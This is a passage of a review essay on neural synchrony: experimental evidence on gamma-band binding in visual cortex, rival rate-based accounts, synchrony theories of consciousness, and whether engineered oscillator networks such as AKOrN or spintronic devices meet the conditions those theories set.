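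Roelfsema, Lamme and Spekreijse ran a similar test in *Synchrony and covariation of firing rates in the primary visual cortex* (2004). Monkeys had to follow a curve from the point they were looking at to a red circle at its end, while ignoring a second curve. The V1 neurons showed no gamma synchrony. In two of the three monkeys, spikes coincided more loosely, over about 100 milliseconds. The correlation was only about 0.01, and it was about the same whether the neurons responded to the same curve or to different curves. The third monkey's neurons didn't synchronize at all. Neurons on the target curve fired faster than neurons on the other curve. Neurons that responded to the same curve also shared random trial-to-trial changes in firing rate most strongly.

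Singer replies that V1 does only simple grouping, so synchrony there need not cover a whole object. Two studies looked at a later visual area, MT, which specialises in motion. Thiele and Stoner (2003) used pairs of overlapping gratings, which can look like one moving pattern or like two surfaces sliding across each other. Synchrony between neurons had no consistent relation to whether the gratings moved as one pattern. By contrast, an earlier study in cats had found more synchrony between neurons responding to a single surface.

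Palanca and DeAngelis (2005) used partly hidden objects and a wider range of neurons. Spike synchrony hardly depended on whether two features belonged together. Gamma synchrony in the local field potential, an electrical signal from many cells, was sometimes higher for grouped features. But the increase was small compared with the differences between recording sites, and it shrank when the display was identical near the receptive fields. This suggests that some apparent grouping effects come from small differences in the stimuli the neurons respond to.

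Singer also argues that critics have focused on sustained rhythms, whereas synchrony in awake animals comes in short, irregular bursts and doesn't always involve an oscillation. This is a fair criticism of studies that measure only rhythms, but it applies less to the curve-tracing and MT experiments, which also compared the timing of spikes.

The evidence from behaving monkeys isn't entirely negative. Some neurons respond differently to an edge depending on which side of it the object is on. *Disinhibitory circuit mediated by connections from vasoactive intestinal polypeptide to somatostatin interneurons* describes an experiment in which pairs of these neurons synchronized more when they responded to the same object, although the synchrony was precise only to within tens of milliseconds. Attention to the object reduced the synchrony, which counts against the hypothesis because people group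 features at least as well when they pay attention.

### Gamma changes with contrast and distance

Two groups of neurons can keep a stable phase relation only if they oscillate at the same frequency. Ray and Maunsell, in *Differences in gamma frequencies across visual cortex restrict their possible use*, found that gamma frequency in V1 of awake monkeys rose steadily with image contrast. When one large pattern had different contrasts in different places, sites only 0.4 millimetres apart had different frequencies. *The Effects of Context and Attention on Spiking Activity* reports that very high contrast also raised gamma frequency in human visual cortex.

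For example, suppose one part of an object produces a rhythm of 40 cycles per second and another part produces one of 45. If they start in phase, they are in opposite phases after 100 milliseconds and back in phase after 200. A later area that relied on phase would assign the two parts to the same object at one moment and to different objects the next.

Two groups of neurons that oscillate at different frequencies can still synchronize if the coupling between them is strong enough, as in the Kuramoto model. *A quantitative theory of gamma synchronization in macaque V1* tested this idea with recordings from sites 1 to 6 millimetres apart while monkeys looked at gratings of varying contrast. Synchrony depended on both the difference in frequency and the distance between sites, which determines how strongly they are connected. On this view, contrast helps determine which parts of an image synchronize.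 That could be useful, since parts of one surface often have similar contrast, but it would also tend to split an object half in shadow.

Distance is a more serious problem. Roelfsema notes that gamma synchrony disappears between neurons more than a few millimetres apart, while the head and legs of an animal that a person is looking at may activate parts of V1 that are centimetres apart. A research group in Marburg, including Gabriel, Al-Shaikhli and Saam, found the same limit in monkeys and attributed it to gamma waves moving across the cortex.

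According to Singer, neurons in the two halves of the brain can fire with no time lag when a contour crosses the middle of the visual field, even though signals take time to travel between them. Cutting the connecting fibres eliminates this synchrony. The brain can therefore synchronize some distant neurons despite these delays, but nobody has shown that it does so for all the parts of an ordinary object.

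### Communication through coherence

Pascal Fries proposed a related idea, communication through coherence, in 2005 and restated it in 2015. It concerns how one brain area selects which signals to receive from another. An oscillating group of neurons is easier to excite at some phases than at others, so signals that arrive at those phases have more effect. An area could respond to one source and not another by keeping the right phase relation with the first. SyncNet's modules similarly weight messages by phase.

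Roelfsema doubts that the brain binds features by synchrony, because gamma synchrony between areas is weak. In one study, spikes in V1 and the next area, V2, synchronized only slightly, and only if the neurons had overlapping receptive fields. The V2 spikes also came about 3 milliseconds later, which is 43 degrees of a 40 Hz cycle. That lag is a problem for binding, because the features of one object should share a phase, and it would grow over several stages. It is less of a problem for communication, since the sending neurons can fire slightly early to allow for the delay.

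The best evidence Roelfsema discusses for separate channels comes from monkeys remembering two items. A decoder identified the items from prefrontal activity about 7 per cent more accurately at the best phase of the gamma cycle than at the worst, and the best phases for the two items were about 5 milliseconds apart. But even at the worst phase, the decoder reached more than 90 per cent of its maximum accuracy. Phase therefore carried a little information about the items but did not keep them in separate channels.

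Coherence between areas may also be a by-product of their connections. Field potentials mainly reflect the signals that neurons receive. If V1 oscillates and sends spikes to V2, the field in V2 will contain some of V1's rhythm even if V2's own neurons don't follow it. The two areas then appear coherent because they are communicating. A stronger rhythm in V1 or more connections to V2 would increase this coherence. Finding coherence between two areas is therefore not enough to show that coherence controls which signals pass between them.

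### Binding by a higher firing rate

Roelfsema proposes instead that the brain binds an object's features by raising the firing rates of all the neurons that represent them. A wave of activity first passes up through the visual areas in about 100 milliseconds. Feedback and sideways connections then spread extra activity from one feature of the object to the next, following cues such as similar colour and continuous edges. In psychological terms, this is attention spreading through the object.

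In curve tracing, extra activity in V1 spreads along the target curve, appearing about 113 milliseconds after the picture is shown near the start of the curve and after about 240 milliseconds near the end. People also take longer to judge whether two points lie on the same object when the points are farther apart, especially if the path between them is narrow. A model in which activity spreads faster through wide regions predicted these reaction times well, with a correlation of 0.76.

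When researchers silenced V1 in mice just after its first response, the mice could still detect a striped patch on a grey background but could no longer pick out a figure from a textured background. This is strong evidence that grouping needs V1's later activity, but it can't separate the role of firing rate from that of timing, because silencing neurons removes both.

Singer's main objection is that firing rate already represents other things, such as contrast. Suppose neurons fire 20 times a second for an ordinary feature and 26 times for one that belongs to the attended object. High contrast could also produce a rate of 26. Roelfsema answers that attention affects some neurons much more than others. If both kinds fire at 26, the contrast is high, but if only the strongly affected neurons fire at 26 and the others fire at 20, the feature belongs to the attended object.

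Singer also considers firing rates too slow, since it could take several hundred milliseconds to tell which neurons are firing faster. Roelfsema treats this slowness as a prediction of the rate theory, and the delays in curve tracing support it. Synchrony could mark the red circle and the blue square at the same time, whereas raised firing can only mark one and then the other. People seem able to trace only one curve at a time, which fits the rate theory better. This doesn't rule out synchrony, because the brain might form several groups at once but be able to use only one at a time.

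### A synchrony model that predicts what people see

Karimian, Roberts and colleagues make the most detailed recent case for synchrony in *Principles of gamma synchrony predict figure–ground perception in texture stimuli*. People looked at a field of small ring-shaped patches, some of which formed a figure, and reported the figure's orientation. The researchers varied how far apart the patches were and how much contrast differed between patches in the figure, while keeping average contrast the same inside and outside it.

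They then built a model of V1 from coupled oscillators. Contrast sets each oscillator's frequency, and distance sets the coupling strength, with values taken from recordings in monkeys. The model predicts that the figure's oscillators will synchronize if the contrasts are similar enough or the patches close enough. On a graph of frequency difference against coupling strength, the region where they synchronize forms a wedge known as an Arnold tongue.

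People's accuracy followed much the same pattern. By one measure, the synchrony model achieved 89 per cent of the best match possible given the random variation in the data, and by another it achieved 79 per cent. Training improved people's performance in a way consistent with stronger coupling. Karimian and colleagues therefore see gamma's dependence on contrast and distance as part of how grouping works rather than as a fault.

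The journal *eLife* published the reviewers' comments with the paper. One reviewer noted that the study didn't record participants' brain activity, so it couldn't show that gamma was involved. The original model also received only the figure, without its background. Karimian and colleagues added simulations with the background, and the figure still formed a synchronized group.

The reviewer's most important concern was that the images might explain the match without any synchrony. Contrast and spacing almost entirely determine synchrony in the model, so its effect can't be separated from theirs in these data. Karimian and colleagues responded by using firing rates from the same model to predict people's accuracy. The difference in rate between figure and background predicted accuracy to some extent, but synchrony was a better predictor on data left out of the fitting. This favours synchrony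 but doesn't test Roelfsema's theory, because the model had no mechanism for spreading extra activity through an object. The second reviewer accepted that the results were meaningful but wrote that they were "not a demonstration of mechanism".

Han, Shapley and Xing (2021) reviewed the wider research in *Gamma rhythms in the visual cortex* and concluded that gamma rhythms "are still a mystery". Synchrony might also be something other than a binding mechanism or a by-product. *Spike synchrony as a measure of Gestalt structure* proposes that neurons synchronize when an image has a familiar structure, so synchrony would indicate how expected the image is.

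### What an artificial network can show

Artificial networks are most helpful in answering Shadlen and Movshon's objection that synchrony signals which features belong together but doesn't work out the grouping. In AKOrN, interactions between oscillators help to find objects in images, and GUST learned to find objects using spikes. These networks show that synchrony can be part of the computation that groups features.

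These networks bind features by synchrony under conditions that the brain may not share. AKOrN worked best when any patch of the image could influence any other directly, whereas gamma synchrony in V1 fades within a few millimetres. The Complex AutoEncoder stores exact phases and a clustering program reads them out, but a cortical neuron has to detect coincidences among thousands of noisy inputs.

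A synchrony network that separates objects is evidence that synchrony is sufficient for the task, but not that the brain uses it, because slot networks and ordinary transformers can separate objects too. Testing whether the brain uses synchrony would require an experiment on the brain itself, such as disrupting the relative timing of spikes in an animal's brain while leaving firing rates unchanged. If binding depends on synchrony, the animal should start to confuse which features belong together.

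## What do synchrony theories of consciousness require?

Besides matching phases, most theories that link consciousness to synchrony require activity that is coordinated across distant parts of the brain, regroups from moment to moment, and affects memory and behaviour. Doubts about binding in the early visual cortex don't refute these theories, because several of them concern synchrony between distant areas.

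### Crick and Koch's proposal

The first explicit link between binding and a theory of consciousness, according to Revonsuo and Newman (1999), in *Binding and Consciousness*, came from Crick and Koch (1990), in *Towards a neurobiological theory of consciousness*. Nobody had found a brain area whose neurons correspond to everything a person sees, so Crick and Koch looked for something that could temporarily unite many areas. They proposed that a person becomes aware of an object in four steps:

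1. Neurons in different areas respond to the object's colour, shape and motion.
2. Attention selects the object's location, usually because the object stands out from its surroundings.
3. Feedback, perhaps through the thalamus (a structure deep in the brain that exchanges signals with the cortex), brings the relevant neurons into a shared rhythm of about 40 to 70 cycles per second.
4. This rhythm activates working memory, which holds the object for a few seconds.

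Attention may move to a new object about every 60 milliseconds, which allows three cycles per object at 50 cycles per second. But people seem to see a whole scene at once. Crick and Koch therefore suggested, very tentatively, that people also have a "fleeting awareness" that covers a great deal but lasts only a fraction of a second. It would include only features that the brain binds through built-in wiring or long practice, such as the points along a line or the parts of a familiar letter. They proposed synchrony for binding new combinations of features, so even in 1990 their theory didn't make all awareness depend on it.

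Crick and Koch (2003) no longer considered synchronized firing sufficient for awareness. They described groups of neurons as coalitions that compete like parties in an election, with the winner determining what the person is aware of. Synchrony helps a new coalition compete, but it may be unnecessary for a single bar on an empty background, where there may be no competition, or once a coalition has won. The features of an object are bound because their neurons belong to the same coalition. This version is harder to refute because a person could be aware of something without any synchrony at the time.

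### Synchrony as a gate

In *Does Time Help to Understand Consciousness?*, Engel, Fries, Singer and colleagues (1999) argue that synchrony helps select which signals reach awareness. They consider it one likely condition for awareness, alongside attention, working memory and structured representation, which Engel describes as the ability to establish specific relationships between the things represented. Engel and Singer later linked synchrony to arousal too. They don't require synchrony to occur at 40 cycles per second, or in any regular rhythm, although gamma rhythms may help distant neurons synchronize.

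The main evidence for synchrony theories comes from binocular rivalry. When each eye sees a different pattern, perception switches between the two. In awake cats, neurons in V1 synchronized only for the pattern that the cat was tracking, while their average activity didn't show which pattern this was. Since the images didn't change, they can't explain the difference in synchrony.

The philosopher Ian Gold objected that a pattern the cat sees is also a pattern its brain has bound, so the experiment can't separate awareness from binding. Valerie Hardcastle objected that synchrony might only accompany awareness, or contribute to it as indirectly as the brain's oxygen supply does. Engel and colleagues accept that the experiment doesn't prove causation, but they point to insect studies in which drugs blocked synchrony without changing average firing rates, and the insects became worse at telling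 stimuli apart. This is good evidence that synchrony can affect perception, but an animal can discriminate poorly without losing awareness.

### Rhythms across the brain

Rodolfo Llinás proposed that consciousness depends on resonance between the thalamus and the cortex at about 40 cycles per second, so synchrony within the cortex alone would not be enough. In his theory, one set of loops between the thalamus and cortex carries the content of experience and another brings that content together.

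In *Neural Synchrony and the Unity of Mind*, Varela and Thompson focus more on large-scale synchrony than on a particular circuit. Their theory requires widely separated brain areas to phase-lock precisely for a fraction of a second, at frequencies anywhere from 6 to 80 cycles per second. This would combine perception with memory, emotion and plans for movement in a single moment of experience. The areas then have to uncouple so that the next moment can form.

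In one experiment, people looked at high-contrast black-and-white pictures of faces while electrodes on the scalp recorded brain activity. Most people recognise such faces easily when they are upright but see only meaningless shapes when they are upside down. The strength of gamma activity was similar in both cases, but long-range phase synchrony differed. When people saw a face, synchrony increased 200 to 260 milliseconds after the picture appeared. It then fell well below its normal level at around 500 milliseconds and rose again at around 700 milliseconds, when they pressed a button to report what they saw.

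The participants were presumably aware of the black and white shapes even when they didn't see a face, so the experiment compares recognition with a failure to recognise rather than awareness with its absence. A study of cats has a similar limitation. Activity in visual, parietal and motor areas became more correlated while the cats watched for a change in a pattern and pressed a key, but the correlation disappeared while they received their food. The cats presumably didn't lose consciousness when the food arrived, so the correlation was more closely tied to attention to the task than to consciousness. Varela and Thompson acknowledge that the human evidence is only correlational.

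Varela and Thompson also argue that neurons produce the overall pattern of activity and that this pattern in turn constrains the neurons. In one person with epilepsy, perceptual tasks changed the timing of abnormal electrical spikes. This shows that activity elsewhere in the brain can influence a local group of neurons, but not that consciousness can. More speculatively, Varela and Thompson suggest that consciousness depends on the brain, the living body and the body's interaction with the world.

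### Resonance in all matter

*The Easy Part of the Hard Problem* (Hunt and Schooler, 2019) starts from panpsychism, the view that all matter has at least some trace of experience. Its theory therefore addresses the combination problem, which is how tiny experiences could combine into a larger one, and doesn't try to explain how experience arises from matter that has none.

According to the shared-resonance account, everything oscillates, and things that are close together and coupled strongly enough come to share a frequency. Information can then flow between them faster, and their separate experiences combine. The boundary of the combined experience depends on the frequency and the signal speed. For example, a signal moving at 10 metres per second covers 25 centimetres during one cycle at 40 cycles per second, but about 1.7 metres at 6 cycles per second, so a slower rhythm could unite a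 larger system.

Hunt and Schooler call this a field theory, in which the physical fields associated with matter and energy are the seat of consciousness. UC Santa Barbara's *Frontiers Editorial* (2024) presents their paper as the anchor article for a collection on electromagnetic theories of consciousness.

Hunt and Schooler's theory is difficult to test because it is so broad. Its examples of synchrony include lasers and fireflies that flash together. Hunt and Schooler think an individual firefly probably has a basic form of consciousness. If shared resonance is enough to combine experiences, a whole swarm might have a single experience too. They propose looking for signs of consciousness in neural activity, behaviour and creative work, but these signs would be of little help in deciding whether a laser is conscious.

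### Six conditions

Despite their differences, the five theories suggest a short list of conditions that researchers could test:

1. **The activity is coordinated in real time.** Recording when each unit acts would test this. All five theories require it, although Engel and colleagues don't require a regular rhythm.
2. **The units affect one another.** Two lamps on the same timer flash together without any influence between them, so a test has to disturb one unit and see whether the other responds. Hunt and Schooler state this condition most directly, and Llinás's loops also depend on it. Varela and Thompson add that the overall pattern must influence its parts.
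3. **The coordination covers a large system.** This is central for Varela and Thompson. Crick and Koch also wanted to unite many areas of the brain, and Engel and colleagues think coherence across different neural systems is very likely necessary. Llinás requires it to include both the thalamus and the cortex. Hunt and Schooler set no minimum size.
4. **The groups change.** Units should join one group and later leave it for another. Crick and Koch describe a temporary set of neurons, and Varela and Thompson expect groups to break up actively instead of just fading.
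5. **The synchrony affects memory and behaviour.** Disrupting it should change what a subject remembers or reports. Memory is essential to Crick and Koch's 1990 account, while Engel and colleagues also emphasise attention and selection. Hunt and Schooler require neither memory nor the ability to report.
6. **The system is made of the right material or has the right anatomy.** Llinás requires a thalamus and a cortex, and Crick and Koch tie consciousness to neurons. Varela and Thompson suggest that a living body may be necessary. Hunt and Schooler allow any kind of matter.

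A system that met all six conditions might still not be conscious, because most of the theories present their conditions as necessary but not sufficient.

### From bound features to one experience

The philosophers Tim Bayne and David Chalmers distinguish object unity from phenomenal unity. Experiences of red and of a circle have object unity if they present the same thing as red and circular. They have phenomenal unity if the subject has them together, as parts of one experience. A person looking at a red circle and a blue square binds each colour to its own shape but sees both objects in one experience, which might also include music and a headache.

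Phenomenal unity is a problem for any theory that moves directly from binding by synchrony to consciousness. If equal phases made an experience unified, the circle and the square, which have different phases, should produce two separate experiences.

One possible solution is to look for unity at a larger scale, as Varela and Thompson do. Another is to give frequency and phase different roles. Two groups that stay 180 degrees out of phase still share a frequency, so the shared frequency could unite them in one experience while the phase difference keeps the objects separate. Hunt and Schooler's idea of resonance is compatible with this second proposal, since it emphasises frequency. But the proposal would still need evidence that locking at a common frequency produces phenomenal unity rather than just coordinating the two groups.

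Antti Revonsuo raised the related problem that the brain might need synchrony to organise what a person sees but not to keep the person aware of it. Revonsuo's team used random-dot stereograms, pairs of dot patterns that reveal a shape in depth when the two eyes' images fuse. Gamma activity increased as people fused the images, but during continued viewing it didn't differ between patterns that formed a coherent shape and patterns that didn't.

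Engel and colleagues replied that the participants probably knew what to expect, and that the task didn't require them to pay attention to the shape. They also pointed out that Revonsuo's team had measured the strength of gamma activity at each electrode but not synchrony between electrodes. The experiment with faces supports this last point, because synchrony differed even though gamma strength was similar. Revonsuo's result is therefore better evidence against gamma strength as a sign of awareness than against long-range synchrony.

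### Binding without awareness

If the brain can bind features without awareness, binding can't be sufficient for consciousness. Engel and colleagues think this happens, and cite two conditions caused by brain damage. People with blindsight can point fairly accurately to objects they say they can't see. People with spatial neglect fail to notice things on one side of space. In both conditions, stimuli that people don't report seeing can influence their later responses, and the brain sometimes appears to complete a pattern from its parts.

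These effects may not involve the kind of binding that synchrony is supposed to explain. A familiar object could activate a combination unit that the brain had already formed. A stricter test would use at least two objects whose features could be paired wrongly.

Ewa Wojciulik and Nancy Kanwisher came closer to this in 1998 with a patient who had damage to both parietal lobes. The patient couldn't reliably report which word had which colour, but performance on a colour-naming task showed that the brain had registered the pairing. This suggests binding without awareness of the combination, but the patient was still aware of the words and colours themselves, and the evidence comes from only one case.

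The main reply to evidence of unconscious binding is that such binding is limited. Liad Mudrik, Nathan Faivre and Koch argued in 2014 that the brain can combine information without awareness, but only over shorter distances and times, or when the associations are simple or were first learned consciously. This fits Crick and Koch's 1990 distinction between well-practised and new combinations. Humans might still need awareness to bind new features flexibly.

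Gamma activity is not a reliable sign of awareness. It can occur in anaesthetised animals, and people can be conscious of something without a clear increase in it. These findings count against using gamma strength alone to detect consciousness, but they leave open whether precise synchrony between distant brain areas plays a part.

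## Do engineered synchrony networks satisfy theories of consciousness?

No engineered network meets all the conditions that synchrony theories of consciousness suggest. The networks that bind features best only calculate their phases as numbers in a program, and the devices that physically synchronize are very small and bind very little. Whether the synchrony must be physical depends on why synchrony is supposed to produce consciousness, and philosophers disagree about that.

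### Five systems

The six conditions are real-time coordination, influence between units, large scale, changing groups, an effect on memory and behaviour, and the right material or anatomy. The table compares five systems on the first five conditions. The harmonic oscillator network is the four-unit version that Carvalho and colleagues built on an analog computer. GUST is the spiking network that learned to separate squares and triangles. The spintronic oscillators are the three that Romera and colleagues used to recognise cheeses.

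| System | Does it oscillate in real time? | Do phases affect one another? | How far does synchrony extend? | Do groups change? | What uses the synchrony? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complex AutoEncoder | No, it stores phases as numbers | Only forwards, from layer to layer | Across one small image | No, it makes a single pass | Later layers, through the gate |
| AKOrN | No, it calculates each turn in steps | Yes, in the calculation | Across a whole image, with attention | They form and then settle | The readout |
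| Harmonic oscillator network | Yes, as voltages | Yes, through the wiring | Four units at most | Untested, with one digit at a time | A separate computer, which classifies the voltages |
| GUST | No, it simulates spikes | Yes, in the calculation | Across one object in a small image | Yes, as shapes move | Its autoencoder |
| Spintronic oscillators | Yes, as voltages | Yes, through shared wires | Three units | They lock only at certain currents | Measuring equipment |

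None of the five networks contains neurons, a thalamus or a living body, so they all fail the last condition as stated by Llinás and by Crick and Koch. Hunt and Schooler, however, accept any kind of matter.

Time in AKOrN is a count of steps, so a user could pause the program halfway through, resume it a week later and get the same phases. Carvalho and colleagues point out that time is abstract in a digital simulation, whereas a circuit runs for a definite number of seconds. Their digital model took in one pixel per step, and a step had no set length. To move the model to the circuit, they had to choose a real duration for each digit and rescale the other settings to fit.

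A computer running AKOrN has some physical synchrony because its circuits all follow a clock signal, but the circuits do not synchronize one another. The clock ticks the same way whether or not AKOrN's phases agree.

The two physical systems are weakest in their use of synchrony. A logger recorded the analog circuit's four voltages, and an ordinary computer worked out the digit from the recording without sending the answer back to the circuit. In GUST, the autoencoder's output depends on which neurons fire together, and that output influences when they fire next. Synchrony therefore affects the network's own processing, but this falls well short of the working memory in Crick and Koch's 1990 proposal.

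Varela and Thompson's theory requires synchronized groups that keep breaking up, which is also harder to achieve than it looks. Dan and Wu designed S²-Net, their network of paired spiking neurons and oscillators, to synchronize only partly and briefly, as they believe the brain does. But they also prove that its oscillators converge to a stable arrangement when the couplings are symmetric and the phase lags are suitable. Its groups could keep breaking up only if its input or phase lags kept changing.

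Hunt and Schooler's theory, which sets no minimum size and doesn't require memory, gives different results. The three spintronic oscillators are close together, affect one another and share a frequency, so they are good candidates for a combined experience, while AKOrN is not. The array of 105,000 synchronized oscillators would be an even better candidate, though it performs no task. This seems to be more a reason to doubt that shared resonance is enough for consciousness than a reason to think the array is conscious.

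### Why the best binders don't oscillate

The table suggests a trade-off between binding and physical oscillation. AKOrN can separate several textured objects in one image, but nobody has tested the analog harmonic oscillator network or the spintronic oscillators on more than one pattern at a time.

The one clear exception is Cosp and Madrenas's 2001 chip, which physically synchronized and kept three shapes apart, although its rule for grouping pixels was trivial.

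The trade-off therefore probably comes from engineering. A program can recalculate millions of couplings for every image, but a circuit needs components that can change each one. Software is also much easier to train. Allibhoy and Pasqualetti give a mathematical reason to expect that designs could move from software to hardware. Phase reduction theory shows that many different physical oscillators follow the same general equations for how their phases affect one another, so a network designed with those equations could in principle run on several kinds of device.

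Nobody has yet built a good binding network in oscillator hardware. Hays expects synchronization-based attention to suit spintronic or vanadium dioxide oscillators, but has tested it only in software. Pasqualetti and Guo simulated some of the flaws of real devices, but left out signal delays across the network and the resources needed to set the couplings.

Suppose someone built AKOrN from physical oscillators and it found exactly the same objects as the software version. Only the physical version would meet the condition of real-time coordination. Could that difference make one of them conscious and not the other?

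### A dilemma for synchrony theories

If synchrony matters for consciousness because of what it computes, the program is at no disadvantage. But Slot Attention also groups features, often at least as well as synchrony networks do. If AKOrN counts as a candidate for this reason, Slot Attention should too, and perhaps so should ordinary transformers. Synchrony would then be one of several ways to group features and would no longer be required for consciousness.

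If a theory requires synchrony as a physical event, the AKOrN program doesn't satisfy it, however well the program binds features. The physical version of AKOrN might, but so might two pendulum clocks hanging from the same beam, which oscillate in real time and can synchronize each other by moving the beam slightly. Godfrey-Smith (2026), in *Biology, Brain Rhythms, and Consciousness*, uses pendulum clocks to make the point that synchronization in itself has nothing to do with minds.

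A synchrony theorist therefore has to explain either why slots don't count or why clocks don't.

### Causal organization at the right grain

The best reply to the problem of slots is that a system's internal organization matters, not just its results. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) gives the example of a lookup table, which could produce the same outputs as a recurrent network while working in a completely different way. Similarly, AKOrN and Slot Attention could find the same objects but be organized differently. If someone turned one of AKOrN's oscillators by 20 degrees partway through a run, the oscillators coupled to it would turn too. Slot Attention has no phases, and changing one of its slots would instead change which patches are assigned to it.

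David Chalmers's principle of organizational invariance is the best-known version of this view. It holds that two systems with the same functional organization at a fine enough grain have the same experiences, even if one is made of neurons and the other of silicon. *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (Chalmers, 1995) defines a functional organization by the number of components, the possible states of each one, and the rules by which each state depends on the previous states of all the components and on any input. A grain is fine enough if it determines everything the system is disposed to do. Chalmers thinks that individual neurons are probably fine enough in the brain.

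Chalmers supports the principle with a thought experiment. Surgeons replace a person's neurons one by one with silicon chips that do exactly the same job, so the person's behaviour never changes. If silicon can't support experience, either a single replacement ends it all at once, or it fades gradually. In the second case, someone halfway through the process would insist that a basketball player's uniform looked bright red while experiencing a pale pink. This person would be thinking clearly but wrong about almost every experience. Chalmers finds both outcomes implausible, and concludes that the silicon brain is probably conscious.

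In another version, the person has a neural circuit and a silicon copy of it, with a switch between them. If the material affected experience, flipping the switch could turn the person's experience of an apple from red to blue and back without the person noticing.

These arguments leave open the possibility of conscious software, but they give little support to the claim that AKOrN is conscious. The principle is about systems that duplicate the organization of something already conscious. AKOrN uses the same kind of equation as some models of the brain, which is very far from duplicating a brain neuron by neuron. Mogensen notes in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that the principle is compatible with a world in which only neurons and similar cells can realize the necessary organization, so it may not even apply to silicon in practice.

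### Is timing part of the organization?

A silicon circuit that runs much slower than the brain can't simply replace a neural one, so Chalmers admits that the switching experiment doesn't rule out that a change of speed alone would change experience. He considers this possibility arbitrary and unlikely.

Changing the speed of an entire network by the same factor preserves its synchrony. If two neurons fire 12.5 milliseconds apart in a 25-millisecond cycle, they are 180 degrees out of phase. In a copy that runs ten times slower, they fire 125 milliseconds apart in a 250-millisecond cycle and are still 180 degrees out of phase.

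In a program, an oscillator's phase need not match the time at which the processor updates it. The processor may update two in-phase oscillators one after the other, or two opposite-phase oscillators together. Chalmers defines organization by which states depend on which earlier states, so this mismatch need not matter under his definition, though it matters a great deal to anyone who thinks that neurons have to fire at the same moment.

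Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, argues that timing undermines the idea of a perfect functional copy. Two systems can always differ by milliseconds in their timing, or in how closely two processes coincide, so functional similarity is a matter of degree. Each replacement of part of a brain with silicon would change the brain slightly, and the changes would add up, with no guarantee that experience stayed the same.

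Chalmers has replied that neurons are noisy, so a copy only has to stay within the range of what the original might have done anyway. Godfrey-Smith answers that neurons also change each time they are used, so small differences accumulate. Ned Block objects more fundamentally that the thought experiment begs the question. If experience depends on material, it would change during the replacement even if behaviour didn't.

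Carvalho and colleagues' circuit is a small real example of the problem with copies. The circuit was as accurate as the digital model when it had its own readout, but the model's readout usually gave different answers when applied to the circuit and to the model. Whether the two have the same organization therefore depends on whether only accuracy matters or every small voltage does.

### Choosing the grain

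The reply about organization depends on having a way to choose the right grain that isn't a matter of taste. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* argues that a system's formal description can't settle the choice, since many grains fit the same description. It proposes identifying the organization from the system's own dynamics and testing it by intervening on the system. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) adds that the organization must belong to the system itself, not to an observer's interpretation of it.

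Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, describes a measurement that could help. A level of description is causally closed if finer details wouldn't improve predictions of what happens after an intervention at that level. Conventional computers are designed to be closed at the level of software. In the cortex, researchers could test whether the phases of groups of neurons are enough to predict later phases, or whether details such as the chemistry of each cell improve the prediction. If phases were enough, it would be more plausible that a program could reproduce what matters for consciousness by calculating them. If they weren't, AKOrN would be leaving out part of the process that synchrony theories describe.

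It is also unclear what counts as a part of a system. Seth reports an argument by Derek Shiller that, without restrictions, even a bucket of water could briefly have the organization of a brain if someone divided the water up in the right way. Shiller would require each part to play its role through its own causal powers, and argues that current neural networks don't meet this requirement. An oscillator in AKOrN, for example, seems not to meet it, because the oscillator is a short list of numbers in memory and the numbers don't act on one another. The processor reads them, calculates the effect and writes new ones. A defender of software could reply that the processor and memory together make each number depend on the others, which is enough to meet Chalmers's definition.

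### Counting indicators

In a 2023 report, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues derive a list of indicator properties from several scientific theories of consciousness and ask which of those properties an AI system has. A system with more of them is a stronger candidate for consciousness. As Seth notes, they consider only theories compatible with computational functionalism, the view that the right computations are enough for consciousness, and they acknowledge that their conclusions depend on it.

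The proposed indicators of consciousness include recurrent processing and organized, integrated representations of what a system perceives. AKOrN has a reasonable claim to both, since it updates its units repeatedly and groups parts of an image into objects. Slot Attention has much the same claim, since it also runs for several rounds and groups parts of an image. Phases don't count as extra evidence under the indicator approach. Synchrony is therefore optional, which is a consistent position but not a synchrony theory of consciousness.

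### Simulating a rhythm and having one

The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that a simulation of a mind is not a mind. He noted that a simulated rainstorm does not make anyone wet, and he saw no reason to expect a simulation of understanding to actually understand. He also imagined a person operating a system of water pipes with one connection for every synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. The person could produce correct answers in Chinese by opening the right valves, but Searle argued that neither the person nor the pipes would understand them. He concluded that a program copies the formal pattern of a brain's activity without its causal powers.

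Chalmers replies that intuitions about such cases are unreliable, because it seems just as strange that 100 billion neurons should produce experience, yet they do.

According to Seth, a simulation of something is guaranteed to produce it only if computation is sufficient for it. Computation is sufficient for arithmetic, so a computer that simulates a pocket calculator really does add, but it isn't sufficient for rain. Binding, as information processing, is like arithmetic, and AKOrN really does separate the objects in an image, although it only simulates oscillators. Computational functionalists and their critics disagree about whether computation is also sufficient for consciousness, so the comparison with a simulated rainstorm can't settle the question.

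Searle's view implies that AKOrN couldn't be conscious merely by running as a program, but it doesn't imply that the spintronic oscillators are conscious. Searle allowed that an artificial device could have a mind if it had the same causal powers as a brain. Brains oscillate, but he didn't claim that oscillation gives them those powers.

### What computers lack, according to Godfrey-Smith

Godfrey-Smith conjectures that a combination of two kinds of activity in nervous systems is central to felt experience. Neurons affect one another through their connections, and slower electrical rhythms spread across large areas. The rhythms come from charged particles moving back and forth across cell membranes. They affect when neurons fire, and firing affects the rhythms in turn. A computer can model these rhythms without having them.

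The evidence includes an experiment in which Martyna Grabowska and colleagues showed flies a large object and a small one. The objects flickered at different rates, so a fly's brain activity indicated which one it was attending to. Flies usually prefer the large object. When the researchers activated a reward circuit to make the small one more attractive, the flies attended to it more often, and a brain rhythm of 20 to 30 cycles per second locked to its flicker. Godfrey-Smith accepts that this is weaker evidence than changing the rhythm directly and seeing an effect. Some evidence of that kind exists for humans: people did better at memory tasks when electrical stimulation made a slow rhythm more synchronized. But attention and memory are not the same as experience, and many neuroscientists still regard the rhythms as by-products.

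Block also points out that modern lighting and screens expose people to many flicker frequencies, which might be expected to disturb brain rhythms. If these rhythms matter so much to experience, the effects should be obvious, but they aren't. Godfrey-Smith calls this a good question but doesn't answer it.

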